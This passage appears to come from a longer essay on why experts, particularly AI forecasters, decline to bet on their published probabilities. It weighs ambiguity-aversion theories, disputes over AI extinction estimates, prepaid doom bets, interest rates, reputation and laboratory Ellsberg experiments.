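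Ellsberg's experiment shows how disliking ambiguity differs from having no preference. A person who uses the maxmin rule prefers the urn with the known mix. A person who follows Bewley's theory can't rank a bet on red with a 50% chance against one whose chance lies somewhere between 40% and 60%, and might choose either. Bewley admits that Ellsberg's results therefore neither support nor contradict his theory, and he considers the maxmin rule's ability to explain them an advantage.

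Bewley's theory explains refusal better than the maxmin rule when the expert already has money at stake. Suppose the expert will lose $1,000 of consulting work if AI passes the milestone. The worst reasonable probability for this expert is then 60%, and the maxmin rule uses it to judge both buying and selling. A ticket that pays out on the milestone works as insurance, so the expert will pay up to 60 cents for it. The expert will also sell for anything above 60 cents, which leaves no range of prices at which they refuse both sides. If the expert instead owned shares that would gain $1,000 from the milestone, the worst probability would be 10%, and the expert would sell tickets at 25 cents after publicly valuing them at 30. Bewley's expert would still refuse at every price from 10 to 60 cents in both cases, because they compare each bet with the position they are already in.

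Many people who forecast AI work in the field or invest in it, so if they used the maxmin rule, they would often want to bet as a way of insuring themselves. Inertia explains their refusals better. Bewley also mentions experiments by Einhorn and Hogarth that tend to confirm that when an event's probability is vague, people ask more to insure against it than others will pay, even when the event would hurt the buyer.

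Bewley argues that sticking with the status quo is consistent with acting sensibly, though not required by rationality, since nobody can plan for every choice in advance and a person who changes plans only for a clear improvement saves a lot of trouble. He also allows that people may state strong preferences between options their beliefs can't rank, since these statements need not reflect any settled goal. An expert could therefore publish 30% and refuse to trade at 0.25 without contradiction. But the forecast would then be less informative than it seems, because the expert could have published 20% or 45% on the same evidence.

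### Refusing large bets but not small ones

Under both theories, the expert refuses the bet whatever its size. Ten tickets at 0.25 have a worst expected result of −$1.50 and a thousand have one of −$150, so the expert refuses both.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a gentler rule under which size matters. The person still considers several probabilities, but also judges how likely each of them is to be the right one. In the notation of Klibanoff and colleagues, the value of an option f is

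V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ]

Here π is one of the probabilities the person considers, and μ is how likely the person thinks each π is to be correct. If the person dislikes ambiguity, φ flattens as it rises, so an expected loss under one π counts for more than an equal expected gain under another.

For example, an expert might think there is a 60% chance that the milestone's probability is 10% and a 40% chance that it is 60%, which averages to 30%. Buying n tickets at $0.25 each has an expected loss of 0.15n dollars if the probability is 10% and an expected gain of 0.35n dollars if it is 60%. If φ(x) = x − x²/1000, which increases over the range of amounts used here, the tickets' value is 0.05n − 0.0000625n². The first term is the average gain and the second is the penalty for ambiguity. Ten tickets are worth about 49 cents to this expert, nearly all of their 50-cent average gain. The expert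 would most like to buy 400 tickets, would be indifferent between buying 800 and buying none, and would refuse 1,000.

In the smooth model, the penalty for ambiguity grows with the square of the stake, so it almost vanishes when the bet is small. However steep the penalty is, an expert should accept a favourable bet if the stake is small enough. The model becomes the maxmin rule only in the limit, as the dislike of ambiguity becomes infinite. Neither the smooth model nor risk aversion can therefore easily explain why an expert would turn down even a $10 bet at good odds.

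Epstein and Schneider object that the smooth model makes people value coin tosses for no good reason. The expert in the example thinks 800 tickets at that price are worth nothing. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the same expert gets 800 tickets or none. Both results are worth nothing to the expert, but under the smooth model the toss is worth about $10, because on each view of the milestone it has the same expected result as 400 tickets. Under the maxmin rule, a coin toss between a bet and its cash value adds no value, which seems more natural to Epstein and Schneider.

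*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) explains refusal to bet mainly by the size of the stakes. In Hill's example, someone has seen nine black balls in 15 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. A bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white is worth taking if more than 40% of the balls are black. The evidence for that is fair but not strong, since an urn with 40% black balls would produce nine or more in 15 draws slightly less than one time in ten. Hill thinks it reasonable to take this bet but have no definite opinion about one that wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million, even for someone who values every dollar equally. Risking $1 million requires stronger evidence than risking $10, and 15 draws do not provide it.

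In Hill's model, a person prefers one option to another only if they hold the relevant beliefs with enough confidence for the stakes. An AI expert might thus consider probabilities from 25% to 35% when the stake is $10, and from 5% to 70% when it is a year's salary. When a person has to choose, Hill says they can either use only the beliefs that are firm enough for the stakes or go with a hunch, as an entrepreneur might. A forecaster who answers a survey and later refuses a bet may have given a hunch in the survey, where little depended on it, and used only firm beliefs when deciding whether to bet. Someone can test this explanation by offering the forecaster the same odds for a smaller sum.

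### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

People most often argue that nobody can justify a probability when they discuss the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic. The first is to point to similar past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no such record. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with records of smaller impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and how governments will handle it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the extinction probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest on the third way, the forecaster's own judgement.

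They support this with a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade each other but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among participants with a strong forecasting record, the median was 0.38%.

A good track record on other questions would not settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The second forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of telling the two apart by their scores. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*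 that even if AI had caused enough deaths to plot a trend, the trend would describe current AI and not the future systems that people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which argues that AI will change society over decades as electricity did, they describe what they see as a median outcome and say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. In May 2026, they wrote that governments need stronger grounds for restricting AI companies when there is no clear evidence that the feared harms will occur. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends their general view of AI unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, and he doesn't estimate the chance of such a break either. Later that summer, the two still listed the 2024 essay among their foundational work.

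Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only partly justifies an expert who won't bet. They object to governments using these numbers to restrict people's freedom, because a government owes the public an explanation. They don't object to private decision makers using forecasts, and that includes people betting their own money. They also don't think it wrong in principle to give a probability to a unique event, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones with clear definitions. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match humans by 2040 on a definition based on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, though they thought the definition too weak to matter. Their argument therefore does little to justify an expert who publishes a forecast of a well-defined milestone and then refuses to bet on it.

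Even for extinction, the range is wide only as a ratio. An expert who considered every probability from 0.25% to 12% reasonable would have a refusal range less than 12 cents wide, and should be happy to sell a ticket on extinction at 20 cents. Unclear probabilities can't explain a refusal at that price, although the expert might still refuse because no one would be left to settle the bet if extinction happened.

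The policy advice also depends heavily on the rule for handling a range of probabilities. A government that judged each policy by its worst reasonable probability would assume a 12% risk from unrestricted AI development, and might well restrict it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is close to Bewley's rule, with unrestricted development as the status quo. A commenter on the essay asked why policies should not also have to be good if the risk is high. Bewley's theory doesn't explain why, because it takes the status quo as given.

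In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Two experts who both say 25% could divide it very differently. One might put 25% on catastrophe, 75% on no catastrophe and nothing on ignorance. The other might put 0.1% on catastrophe, 0.3% on no catastrophe and 99.6% on ignorance, which also gives 25% if ignorance is left out. If these figures are treated as limits on a probability, the first expert has a single fair price of 0.25, while the second would refuse to bet at any price between 0.001 and 0.997. Lohn warns that this reading can fail when analysts combine conflicting opinions, but for one person's opinion it shows how little we can infer about willingness to bet from the 25% alone.

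### Is it a mistake to bet this way?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, in which a person lets $3 already spent decide which colour to bet on, is a serious objection to the maxmin rule. Epstein and Schneider describe versions of the rule for decisions made in stages, under which people do want to carry out their earlier plans. These versions restrict which sets of probabilities a person may have, and they require the person to know beforehand in what order the information will arrive. Someone who follows a fixed series of forecasting questions might meet that condition, but someone who gets an unexpected challenge on social media does not.

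Nate Soares, a researcher on AI safety, makes a different objection to the maxmin rule in *Knightian uncertainty*. You face one of two boxes and don't know which. Each has a drawer A and a drawer B. In the first box, drawer A holds a gamble with a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of winning $99,300, for an average gain of $3, while drawer B holds $2. In the second box, drawer A's gamble is worth $5 on average and drawer B holds $10. A person who uses the maxmin rule and counts only dollars assumes the worse box, compares $3 with $2, and opens drawer A, despite its 99% chance of losing $1,000 in that box. The rule protects people against unclear probabilities but not against known ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler can answer that u(f) measures how much a person values money, so someone who hates to lose $1,000 would open drawer B. Soares would agree that caution belongs in u(f), and he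 concludes that the rest of the rule is unnecessary.

He also asks people who use the rule why they aren't rich, when they keep refusing bets that pay on average. The question is fair for repeated bets on coins or tennis matches, where the results show whose probabilities were right. It has less force for a single bet on AI in 2045, because the expert says nobody knows whether that bet pays on average.

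Elga's objection is closest to the case of the expert and the two strangers. He offers two bets on an event, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $5 for certain. Bet A is equivalent to selling 25 tickets at 0.60, and bet B to buying 25 at 0.40. A person with a single probability will always take at least one, because A is favourable below 60% and B above 40%. But someone whose probabilities run from 10% to 80% has a worst-case expected loss of $5 on A and $7.50 on B, so they may refuse each in turn. Elga stipulates that the person knows about both bets in advance, cares only about money and won't change their mind about the event between the bets. He thinks that no perfectly rational person would turn both down, but admits that he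 has no further argument for this. He quotes the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would bet neither for an event nor against it at odds of 1 to 2, and who was "sure that cowards may be rational".

Someone who believes in ranges could avoid the problem by always betting as if the probability were the midpoint of the range. With a range of 10% to 80%, that means paying up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to determine an exact probability, it is odd for it to determine an exact price.

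The better reply is that people can plan ahead. Elga accepts this correction, from Seidenfeld and the philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Suppose a person uses the maxmin rule and knows that both bets are coming. They can see that if they take A, they will also want B, because it turns a possible loss into a certain $5. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B and end with nothing. So they take both. Elga concedes that the maxmin rule escapes his argument, but adds that it has other odd results and can require a person to pay to avoid relevant information. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) argues more generally that Elga assumes too much about how a rational person must handle a series of choices.

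Elga's objection also fails against Bewley's theory if the person plans ahead, since taking both bets is better than refusing both under every probability. That leaves offers that arrive without warning. An expert who turns down one stranger in March and another in June may miss a certain gain, but this looks foolish only in hindsight. If both strangers make their offers at once, unclear probabilities explain refusing both no better than suspicion does.

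## Other reasons: disbelief, worthless winnings, reputation and rules

The bluntest explanation for refusing both strangers is that the expert doesn't believe the published 30%. Bryan Caplan, an economist with a long record of public bets, comes close to this view. In *Bets beat the market epistemically* (2021), on the website Econlib, he argues that refusing to bet at all shows that, deep down, "you know that you don't know what you're talking ...". In a 2013 Econlib post, he defends a social norm of betting because it would push frivolous thinkers, who greatly outnumber serious ones, to keep quiet.

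### Does a refusal show disbelief?

The best-known version of the argument is *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post by the economist Alex Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution. Tabarrok argued that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs an honest person, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He was defending the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had offered a critic a bet while his model gave Barack Obama a 75% to 80% chance of re-election. The public editor of the *New York Times*, which published Silver's blog, thought the offer made him look partisan. Tabarrok replied that Silver should be happy to take either side of the bet at his model's odds, and could toss a coin to choose.

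The coin toss answers the charge of partisanship, but it does little to show whether forecasters believe the probabilities they publish. If a forecaster publishes 80% but privately believes 50%, then at a price of 0.80 they expect to lose 30 cents a ticket as a buyer and gain 30 cents as a seller. Before the toss they therefore expect to break even, just as an honest forecaster does. Letting the critic choose the side would penalize the dishonest forecaster, but it would also expose an honest one to losses against any critic who knows more.

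A hidden belief also doesn't fully explain the refusals, because no single probability, published or private, justifies both. An expert who really believes 15% should sell at 0.35. They might still refuse because selling would reveal that they didn't believe the number they published, but then they should accept the same offer if it were anonymous.

Caplan's phrase fits better if the expert has no definite belief at all, as in Bewley's account. Caplan regards such an expert as a bluffer, and Bewley disagrees, considering the expert sensible. Their underlying disagreement is about whether such an expert should have published a single number.

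Some evidence suggests that money makes people more candid. *Accepting Betting* (2013), a blog post, reports an experiment in which 795 people answered factual questions about politics. Those with something at stake gave answers less biased towards their own party, though the experiment didn't show that their answers were more accurate. Some partisans evidently say things they don't quite believe. AI forecasters may do so too, but a survey about past elections is weak evidence of that.

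### A dollar can be worth more in one outcome than in another

The economics blogger Noah Smith objected that Tabarrok and Caplan look at each bet in isolation. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, he argues that the risk of a bet depends mainly on how it relates to everything else a person owns. Readers of the post brought up the physicist Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes after years of studying them. He would be too pleased to mind losing if they existed, and winning the bet would be a small consolation if they didn't.

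An AI expert may be in a similar position. Let p be the expert's probability for the milestone, and let m be the value to the expert of an extra dollar if AI passes it, compared with an extra dollar if AI doesn't. A buyer at price q gains 1 − q with probability p, in the outcome where each dollar counts as m, and loses q with probability 1 − p. The two balance when

q = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If a dollar is worth the same either way, m is 1 and the fair price is p. But suppose the expert owns shares in AI companies that would double their wealth if AI passed the milestone, so that an extra dollar would then be worth half as much to them. With p at 30%, the fair price falls to about 0.18. The expert will refuse to buy at 0.25 despite believing the probability is 30%. Making the bet smaller won't change this, because m stays the same.

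The seller's calculation is the same with the signs reversed, so this expert should be willing to sell at 0.25 and more willing at 0.35. Other holdings change the price at which a person switches from buying to selling, but they don't create a range of prices at which the person refuses to do either. A critic can test this explanation by offering the expert the other side of the bet.

Caplan doubts that people make these calculations. In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, he points out that nobody can work out a stranger's opinions from their investments, and that most people hardly ever change their investments, however often they change their minds. People asked to bet on inflation think about inflation and forget the rest of their finances. Tabarrok recounts in *Bets and Beliefs* that Smith himself once hedged a pair of bets so that he could not lose, but he thinks this is rarely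 possible because many bets concern something that no other asset tracks. Caplan is probably right about a $10 bet on AI, since few researchers would consider how it fits with their pension.

Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, thinks that people's investments are their real bets. In *Must you bet your views?* (2009), he fears that a duty to bet in public would become a tax on ideas, and compares it to a duty to publish one's investments. Caplan replied in 2021 that market prices may already reflect the forecaster's view. Someone who correctly expects AI to pass a milestone by 2030 earns no extra return on AI shares if their price already reflects that, but can still profit by betting against a person who disagrees.

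The value of money varies most when the forecast is about extinction. A ticket that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worth nothing, even to someone certain that it will, because m is zero. The fair price is zero for every p below 1, so refusing to buy one is not evidence of what a person believes.

Abundance from AI could make m either small or large. People often suppose that money will matter little once AI can do most human work, which would make m small for any forecast of very powerful AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, instead models a world in which a household's wealth when such AI arrives determines how much of the automated labour it controls. A dollar would then be worth more in the world with powerful AI. If m were 2, the expert with a 30% forecast would pay up to 46 cents for a ticket.

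Economists disagree about whether expecting powerful AI would raise interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected powerful AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether they expected it to enrich people or to kill them, since neither prospect encourages saving. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model of Maresca's in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the interest rate on safe assets still falls to nearly zero. In that model, investors value a safe future dollar almost as much as a present one. A forecaster who turns down a bet because they expect money to be pointless soon is therefore relying on a second, debatable forecast.

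### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who expects extinction can still bet if the money arrives early enough to spend. In January 2017 Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI beyond human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet of the same kind, made in 2026 with Greg Colbourn, who shares Yudkowsky's fear. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500 plus inflation if the world is still here on 1 January 2030.

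In effect, the pessimist sells a ticket on survival and collects the price at once. For each dollar received, the pessimist owes two dollars after T years, but only if the world survives. Let p now be the pessimist's probability of doom and r the yearly real interest rate. Two dollars due in T years are worth 2/(1 + r)^T today, and the pessimist expects to pay them with probability 1 − p. The bet is therefore a gain if

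1 > 2(1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

The 2017 bet runs for 13 years. At a real interest rate of 5%, (1.05)^13 is about 1.89, and half of that is 0.94, so Yudkowsky gains if he gives doom by 2030 more than about a 6% chance. The 2026 bet runs for about 3.7 years. Over that time a dollar grows only to about $1.20, so Colbourn needs a probability above 40%. The interest rate matters far more for the longer bet:

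| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of doom, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | any chance will do | 29% |

The terms of Caplan's bet were much worse for pessimists in 2026 than in 2017. He suggests that they should also find his victory less likely, because AI has advanced so quickly since the first bet, and he may be right. But at 5% interest, someone who gives doom by 2030 a 20% chance should have accepted the first bet and should refuse the second. Most of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction far below 40% even by 2100, so any of them who turned Caplan down in 2026 would have been acting on their stated belief.

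An optimist who pays up front risks never being repaid. If the optimist gives doom a probability of d and thinks a surviving pessimist will repay with probability s, the bet is worthwhile only if (1 − d) × s is greater than (1 + r)^T / 2, where r is the annual interest rate and T is the number of years until repayment. At 5% interest, Caplan would have to be more than 94% sure of collecting from Yudkowsky, but only 60% sure of collecting from Colbourn. Ted Sanders, a reader of the 2017 post, thought the biggest question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another reader pointed out that a person who truly expects the world to end has less reason to keep money for afterwards. Collateral would reassure the optimist, but a pessimist who has to set aside $500 until 2030 to receive $250 now has no extra money to spend, so the optimist is left with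 betting against people they trust to repay.

The economist Scott Sumner commented on the 2017 post that, apart from the publicity, the bet was just a loan. Caplan half agrees, since he describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. This weakens the bet as a test of belief, because an ordinary bank loan also goes unpaid if the world ends. A pessimist who can borrow at a real rate of 5% would owe the bank about $1.20 per dollar in 2030, against the $2 that Colbourn owes Caplan, so the bank is better at any probability of doom. The formula shows when a prepaid bet is better than doing nothing, which is a lower standard than being better than a bank loan.

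Caplan uses this point against the pessimists. He says he has never met one who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they should if they meant what they said. His argument applies only to people who are nearly certain of doom, because someone who puts the chance at 20% expects an 80% chance of living to face the debt.

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI, looked for ways to bet on his own views in *How can I bet on short timelines*. He gave about a 50% chance that AI would bring humanity to a point of no return by 2030, and said money would be worth roughly nothing to him after that. He concluded that a low-interest loan would be better than any bet, whatever the odds, even if the bet paid him up front. That is too strong, because a bet paid up front works like a loan, and an optimist could offer better terms than a bank. But Kokotajlo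 also said he had little need for money, because modest sums could not buy the knowledge and help he wanted. He proposed instead that people with longer timelines act on his for five years, after which he would act on theirs. One commenter suggested betting on how market odds would move before the point of no return, so that the bet would pay out while money was still useful.

If worthless winnings are the only obstacle, a pessimist should accept a prepaid bet on better terms than a bank would offer. Prepayment does not help someone who is unsure of the probabilities. A person who considers any chance of doom from 10% to 60% reasonable, and who judges each bet by its worst case, will evaluate Colbourn's terms at 10% and refuse them.

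Accepting such a bet is also weak evidence of what someone believes. Yudkowsky explained under Caplan's post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He wanted to use Caplan's luck by having him bet on the survival of the world, and he warned readers not to treat the bet as a firm statement of his own beliefs.

### Money tied up for years

In most bets on AI, neither side is paid up front. To be sure of payment, both sides may deposit their stakes with a third party until the result is known. Suppose the deposits only keep up with inflation and the expert could earn a real 5% a year elsewhere. For a milestone four years away, a dollar deposited today has to return $1.22 to match that. A ticket the expert would otherwise value at 30 cents is then worth 0.30/1.22, or just under 25 cents. To sell a ticket at price q, the expert deposits 1 − q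 for a 70% chance of getting back $1. That chance is worth about 58 cents today, so the expert sells only at 42 cents or more.

Delay alone thus makes this expert refuse to bet at prices from 0.25 to 0.42, even with no fear of informed strangers and no doubt about the 30%. It also explains why the expert would refuse a pair of bets that guarantees a profit, which neither main explanation can do. Buying one ticket at 0.25 and selling another at 0.35 takes deposits of 25 and 65 cents and returns exactly $1 whatever happens with AI. Over four years, that is a return of about 2.7% a year, and the expert can earn more elsewhere.

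The range widens quickly with distance. For a milestone 19 years away, the same expert would buy only below 0.12 and sell only above 0.72. Long horizons are common in bets about AI. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) runs to the end of 2033, and Caplan has another AI bet that runs to 2044. Refusing to bet on a distant milestone could easily be a sign of impatience, but doubts about distant probabilities, which Bewley describes, would lead to the same refusal. Impatience would no longer be a reason to refuse if the deposits earned a normal return, or if people who trust each other bet without deposits. An expert who still refused to trade between 0.12 and 0.72 would have some other reason.

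### Arguments about who won

A forecast such as "AI will match humans by 2030" can be published without the precise terms needed to settle a bet on it. The terms of the $100 bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky cover a corrupted inflation index, the possibility that everyone is living in a simulation, and the heirs of both men. Caplan wins if any unaltered biological humans are still walking about on Earth, or if a person deliberately uses an AI under human control to end the world.

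Even with such care, an expert may fear losing a bet on a technicality. Suppose the expert expects to be right 30% of the time as a buyer and 70% as a seller, but sees a one-in-five chance that, when they are right, a judge will wrongly rule against them. The ticket is then worth 24 cents to them as a buyer. As a seller, they have a 44% chance of having to pay out, so they need at least 44 cents, and they turn down both strangers.

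The other side may also quibble. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern looked for poor predictions to bet against on Long Bets, a website for public wagers that last two years or more and pay the winnings to charity. He expected most of the predictors to back out, argue about technicalities or delay as long as they could. The site required a $50 fee, but no one had to pay their $200 stake until both sides had agreed on the terms.

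Vague wording is easy to mistake for ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense, because in both cases the expert says the question is too unclear to bet on. Better wording fixes only the vagueness. If the expert will bet once both sides have named a trusted judge and a published measure, the doubt was about the contract. Caplan himself judges the bet described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, which requires unusual trust from his opponent.

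### More at stake than the money

A reader told Caplan that his bets of about $100 were too small to mean anything. Caplan replied in a 2010 Econlib post that if such sums meant nothing to academics, he would not find it so hard to get them to bet. He estimated that small stakes put off more than 95% of the people who disagreed with him. He thought the real stake was "$100 plus reputation plus bragging rights".

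Even a small risk to reputation can outweigh the expected gain from a small bet. An expert who gives an AI milestone a 30% chance and spends $10 on tickets at 0.25 gains only $2 on average. If losing, which happens 70% of the time, causes embarrassment worth $3, the bet is no longer worthwhile. Publishing the forecast doesn't carry this risk, because nobody can say a 30% forecast was wrong if AI misses the milestone. But a critic who has won a bet can say for years that the expert was wrong. Caplan's oath as a bettor includes a promise not to shame the loser.

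Famous people have more to lose and receive more challenges. Dourado writes in *Some points on betting* that people often bombarded even him with belligerent challenges, and that Cowen had over 20 times as many Twitter followers. Accepting one bet also invites more. In an Econlib post of December 2024, Sumner gives this as a reason he has never bet on his opinions. He was once sure that Elon Musk was wrong about a criminal case, but he writes that betting Musk and winning would have been a nightmare, because hostile readers would have pestered him with their own bets, many too vague to settle.

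The economist Robin Hanson, who favours betting, argues in *Why Do Bets Look Bad?* that most groups don't admire people who back their claims with money because an offer to bet also sends other messages. It can look like declaring conflict with people who consider themselves allies, or like spending impulsively. It gives an advantage to whoever has more money, which is awkward in a conversation between supposed equals, and it suggests that the speaker is motivated by gain. In many circles it is also bad manners to care so much about whether a casual remark is true. Giving the winnings to charity addresses the appearance of greed, but Hanson suspects that it looks like bringing moneylenders into a temple.

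If Hanson is right, the same person should bet more readily on a forum like LessWrong, where refusing looks bad, than at an academic conference. Anonymity would reduce the worry about reputation more directly. A larger stake can also overcome it. If an expert would give up $100 to avoid the embarrassment of betting, a $2 gain on a $10 bet won't persuade them, but a $2,000 gain on a $10,000 bet will. A larger stake doesn't help if the expert is suspicious of the offer or unsure of the probabilities, and it may make them less willing to bet. Large offers are more likely to come from someone well informed, and Hill's cautious expert is most willing to bet small sums. An expert who turns down $10 but would accept $10,000 on the same terms is therefore more likely to be protecting their reputation or their time. This test fails if the embarrassment grows with the stake, as it might in a much-publicised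 bet.

### Nuisance, employers and the law

Before the 2024 US election, Sumner gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning, while betting markets gave him 60% to 65%. On Sumner's figures, a $100 bet would have gained about $20 on average. He had no troll to deal with, and there was little doubt about how the bet would be settled. He still didn't bet, because opening an account and learning how the markets worked seemed like too much trouble for the money, and he preferred to read novels and watch old Japanese films. For a large bet, he would have had to consult his wife, who would have disliked seeing him lose thousands of dollars on politics. Caplan also thinks that many spouses disapprove of betting. Sumner also objects to what he calls the cult of prediction. He thinks economists should be judged on whether they understand policy, since nobody can forecast things like recessions.

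Other people are bound by rules. An editor at the *New York Times* said he wouldn't want bets like Silver's to become newsroom practice, and AI companies restrict what employees may do with confidential information. Tabarrok proposed a blind trust for journalists, in which the newspaper would stake part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which side only after the election. The law is also an obstacle in many places, because courts will not enforce a private wager and the operator of a real-money market needs a licence. Where a licensed exchange exists, it solves the legal problem, and elsewhere play money or a promised donation may do so. None of these helps someone who morally objects to all gambling, though such objections can change. *Accepting Betting*, which discusses Quaker teaching on gambling, ends with a decision to allow bets on real disagreements about the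 future but not on roulette.

These reasons are unrelated to AI, so they are easy to detect. One test is to offer the expert a small bet, at generous odds, on a fair coin that the expert tosses. Nobody has private information about the coin, and its probability is clear. An expert who also refuses this bet is refusing to gamble, so their refusal to bet on the milestone is no evidence about their forecast.

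## What laboratory experiments show

An experimenter can control who knows what about a bet, which is rarely possible when two people disagree about AI. This makes it possible to test the two main explanations where their predictions differ:

| Question | If people fear private information | If people dislike unclear probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Do they still refuse when nobody can know more than they do? | No, unless from habit | Yes |
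| Do they still refuse when they can choose either side at the same price? | No, unless the counterparty can predict their choice | Yes |
| Does their stated probability change after an offer? | Yes | No |
| Can one guess about what the counterparty knows explain all their refusals? | Yes | No |

Morris proposed the last of these tests, and by that standard the usual choices with Ellsberg's urns show true ambiguity aversion. A participant who avoids red because they think the experimenter put in few red balls can't also avoid black because they think there are few black ones. But Morris suspected that people avoid the unknown urn out of a habit of caution, without working any of this out. He suggested in a footnote that experimenters could vary how much they emphasise their own incentives. If the emphasis changed people's choices, suspicion would be part of the cause.

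To test whether offering people a bet changes the probability they state, experimenters would have to ask for it both before and after the offer. Those who use Ellsberg's urns usually ask only once, or not at all.

A preference for known odds is common but far from universal. Oechssler and Roomets reviewed 39 Ellsberg-type experiments. In the median experiment, 59% of participants were ambiguity averse, according to *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017). Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann question the usual assumption that people dislike ambiguity in general.

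Also unlike a bet on AI, most of these experiments have participants choose between two bets that cost them nothing. Someone who prefers the known urn might still gladly bet on the unknown one if it were the only option. To work out a refusal range from this preference, an experimenter has to measure how much worse the unknown urn seems to the participant.

### Letting participants set the odds

In the standard experiment, the person who fills the unknown urn also pays the winners, so a cautious participant might see that person as a better-informed opponent. Chen (2024), in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, removed this opponent by having participants set the odds for each other. In 16 sessions in Zurich, 418 people each chose one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, knowing that their choice could not affect their own winnings. They then valued four bets: heads and tails on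 a fair coin, and each of the two symbols. A symbol won if most of the other people in the session had chosen it. Participants played the bet they valued most, for a prize of €4.

The odds on the symbols were unclear, but nobody knew more than anyone else. About 22% of participants valued a bet on the coin most, and 78% preferred a symbol. Chen then ran five sessions closer to Ellsberg's design, with 146 people. This time a computer drew one symbol at random from those the other participants had chosen, and each person picked one of the four bets. About 60% picked a symbol.

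The maxmin rule does not easily explain these results. Someone who followed it would bet on a symbol only if the lowest probability they considered reasonable for it was at least one half. People could rarely think that about an urn of unknown contents, but they might think it about other people's taste in symbols. For example, a participant who believes that each of 27 others has a 55% chance of choosing the heart should give the heart about a 70% chance of winning the majority.

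Drawing a single symbol removes this magnifying effect, which may be why the preference for symbols was weaker in the later sessions. Even then, a bet on the more popular symbol had a 55% to 70% chance of winning, depending on the session. In the first experiment, participants also tended to bet on the symbol they had chosen themselves, as if they expected others to share their taste. Chen accepts that people may have slightly disliked ambiguity, but that the hope of better odds outweighed this dislike.

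### Friendly and hostile urn-fillers

Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, kept the informed person but changed that person's motive. They used another of Ellsberg's designs, with 10 red balls and 20 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A participant bets first on either red or black and then, for a separate draw, on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow". Red has a known chance of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a known chance of 2/3, so people who dislike ambiguity choose those two.

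In two versions of the experiment, another participant decided the mix of black and yellow. The person filling the urn either received the same winnings as the bettor or started with €12 and lost whatever the bettor won. In a third version, the experimenter filled the urn and didn't say how.

| Who filled the urn | Bettors who chose the known odds both times |
|---|---|
| A participant who gained when the bettor won | 22.6% |
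| A participant who lost when the bettor won | 48.5% |
| The experimenter | 57.5% |

The 104 bettors had the same information about the balls in every version. The maxmin rule therefore predicts the same choices in each, unless the motive of the person filling the urn changes which mixes of balls a bettor considers reasonable. When the experimenter filled the urn, the results did not differ significantly from those with the hostile participant, but both differed significantly from those with the friendly one. Dominiak and Duersch conclude that people in a standard Ellsberg experiment see the experimenter as an opponent.

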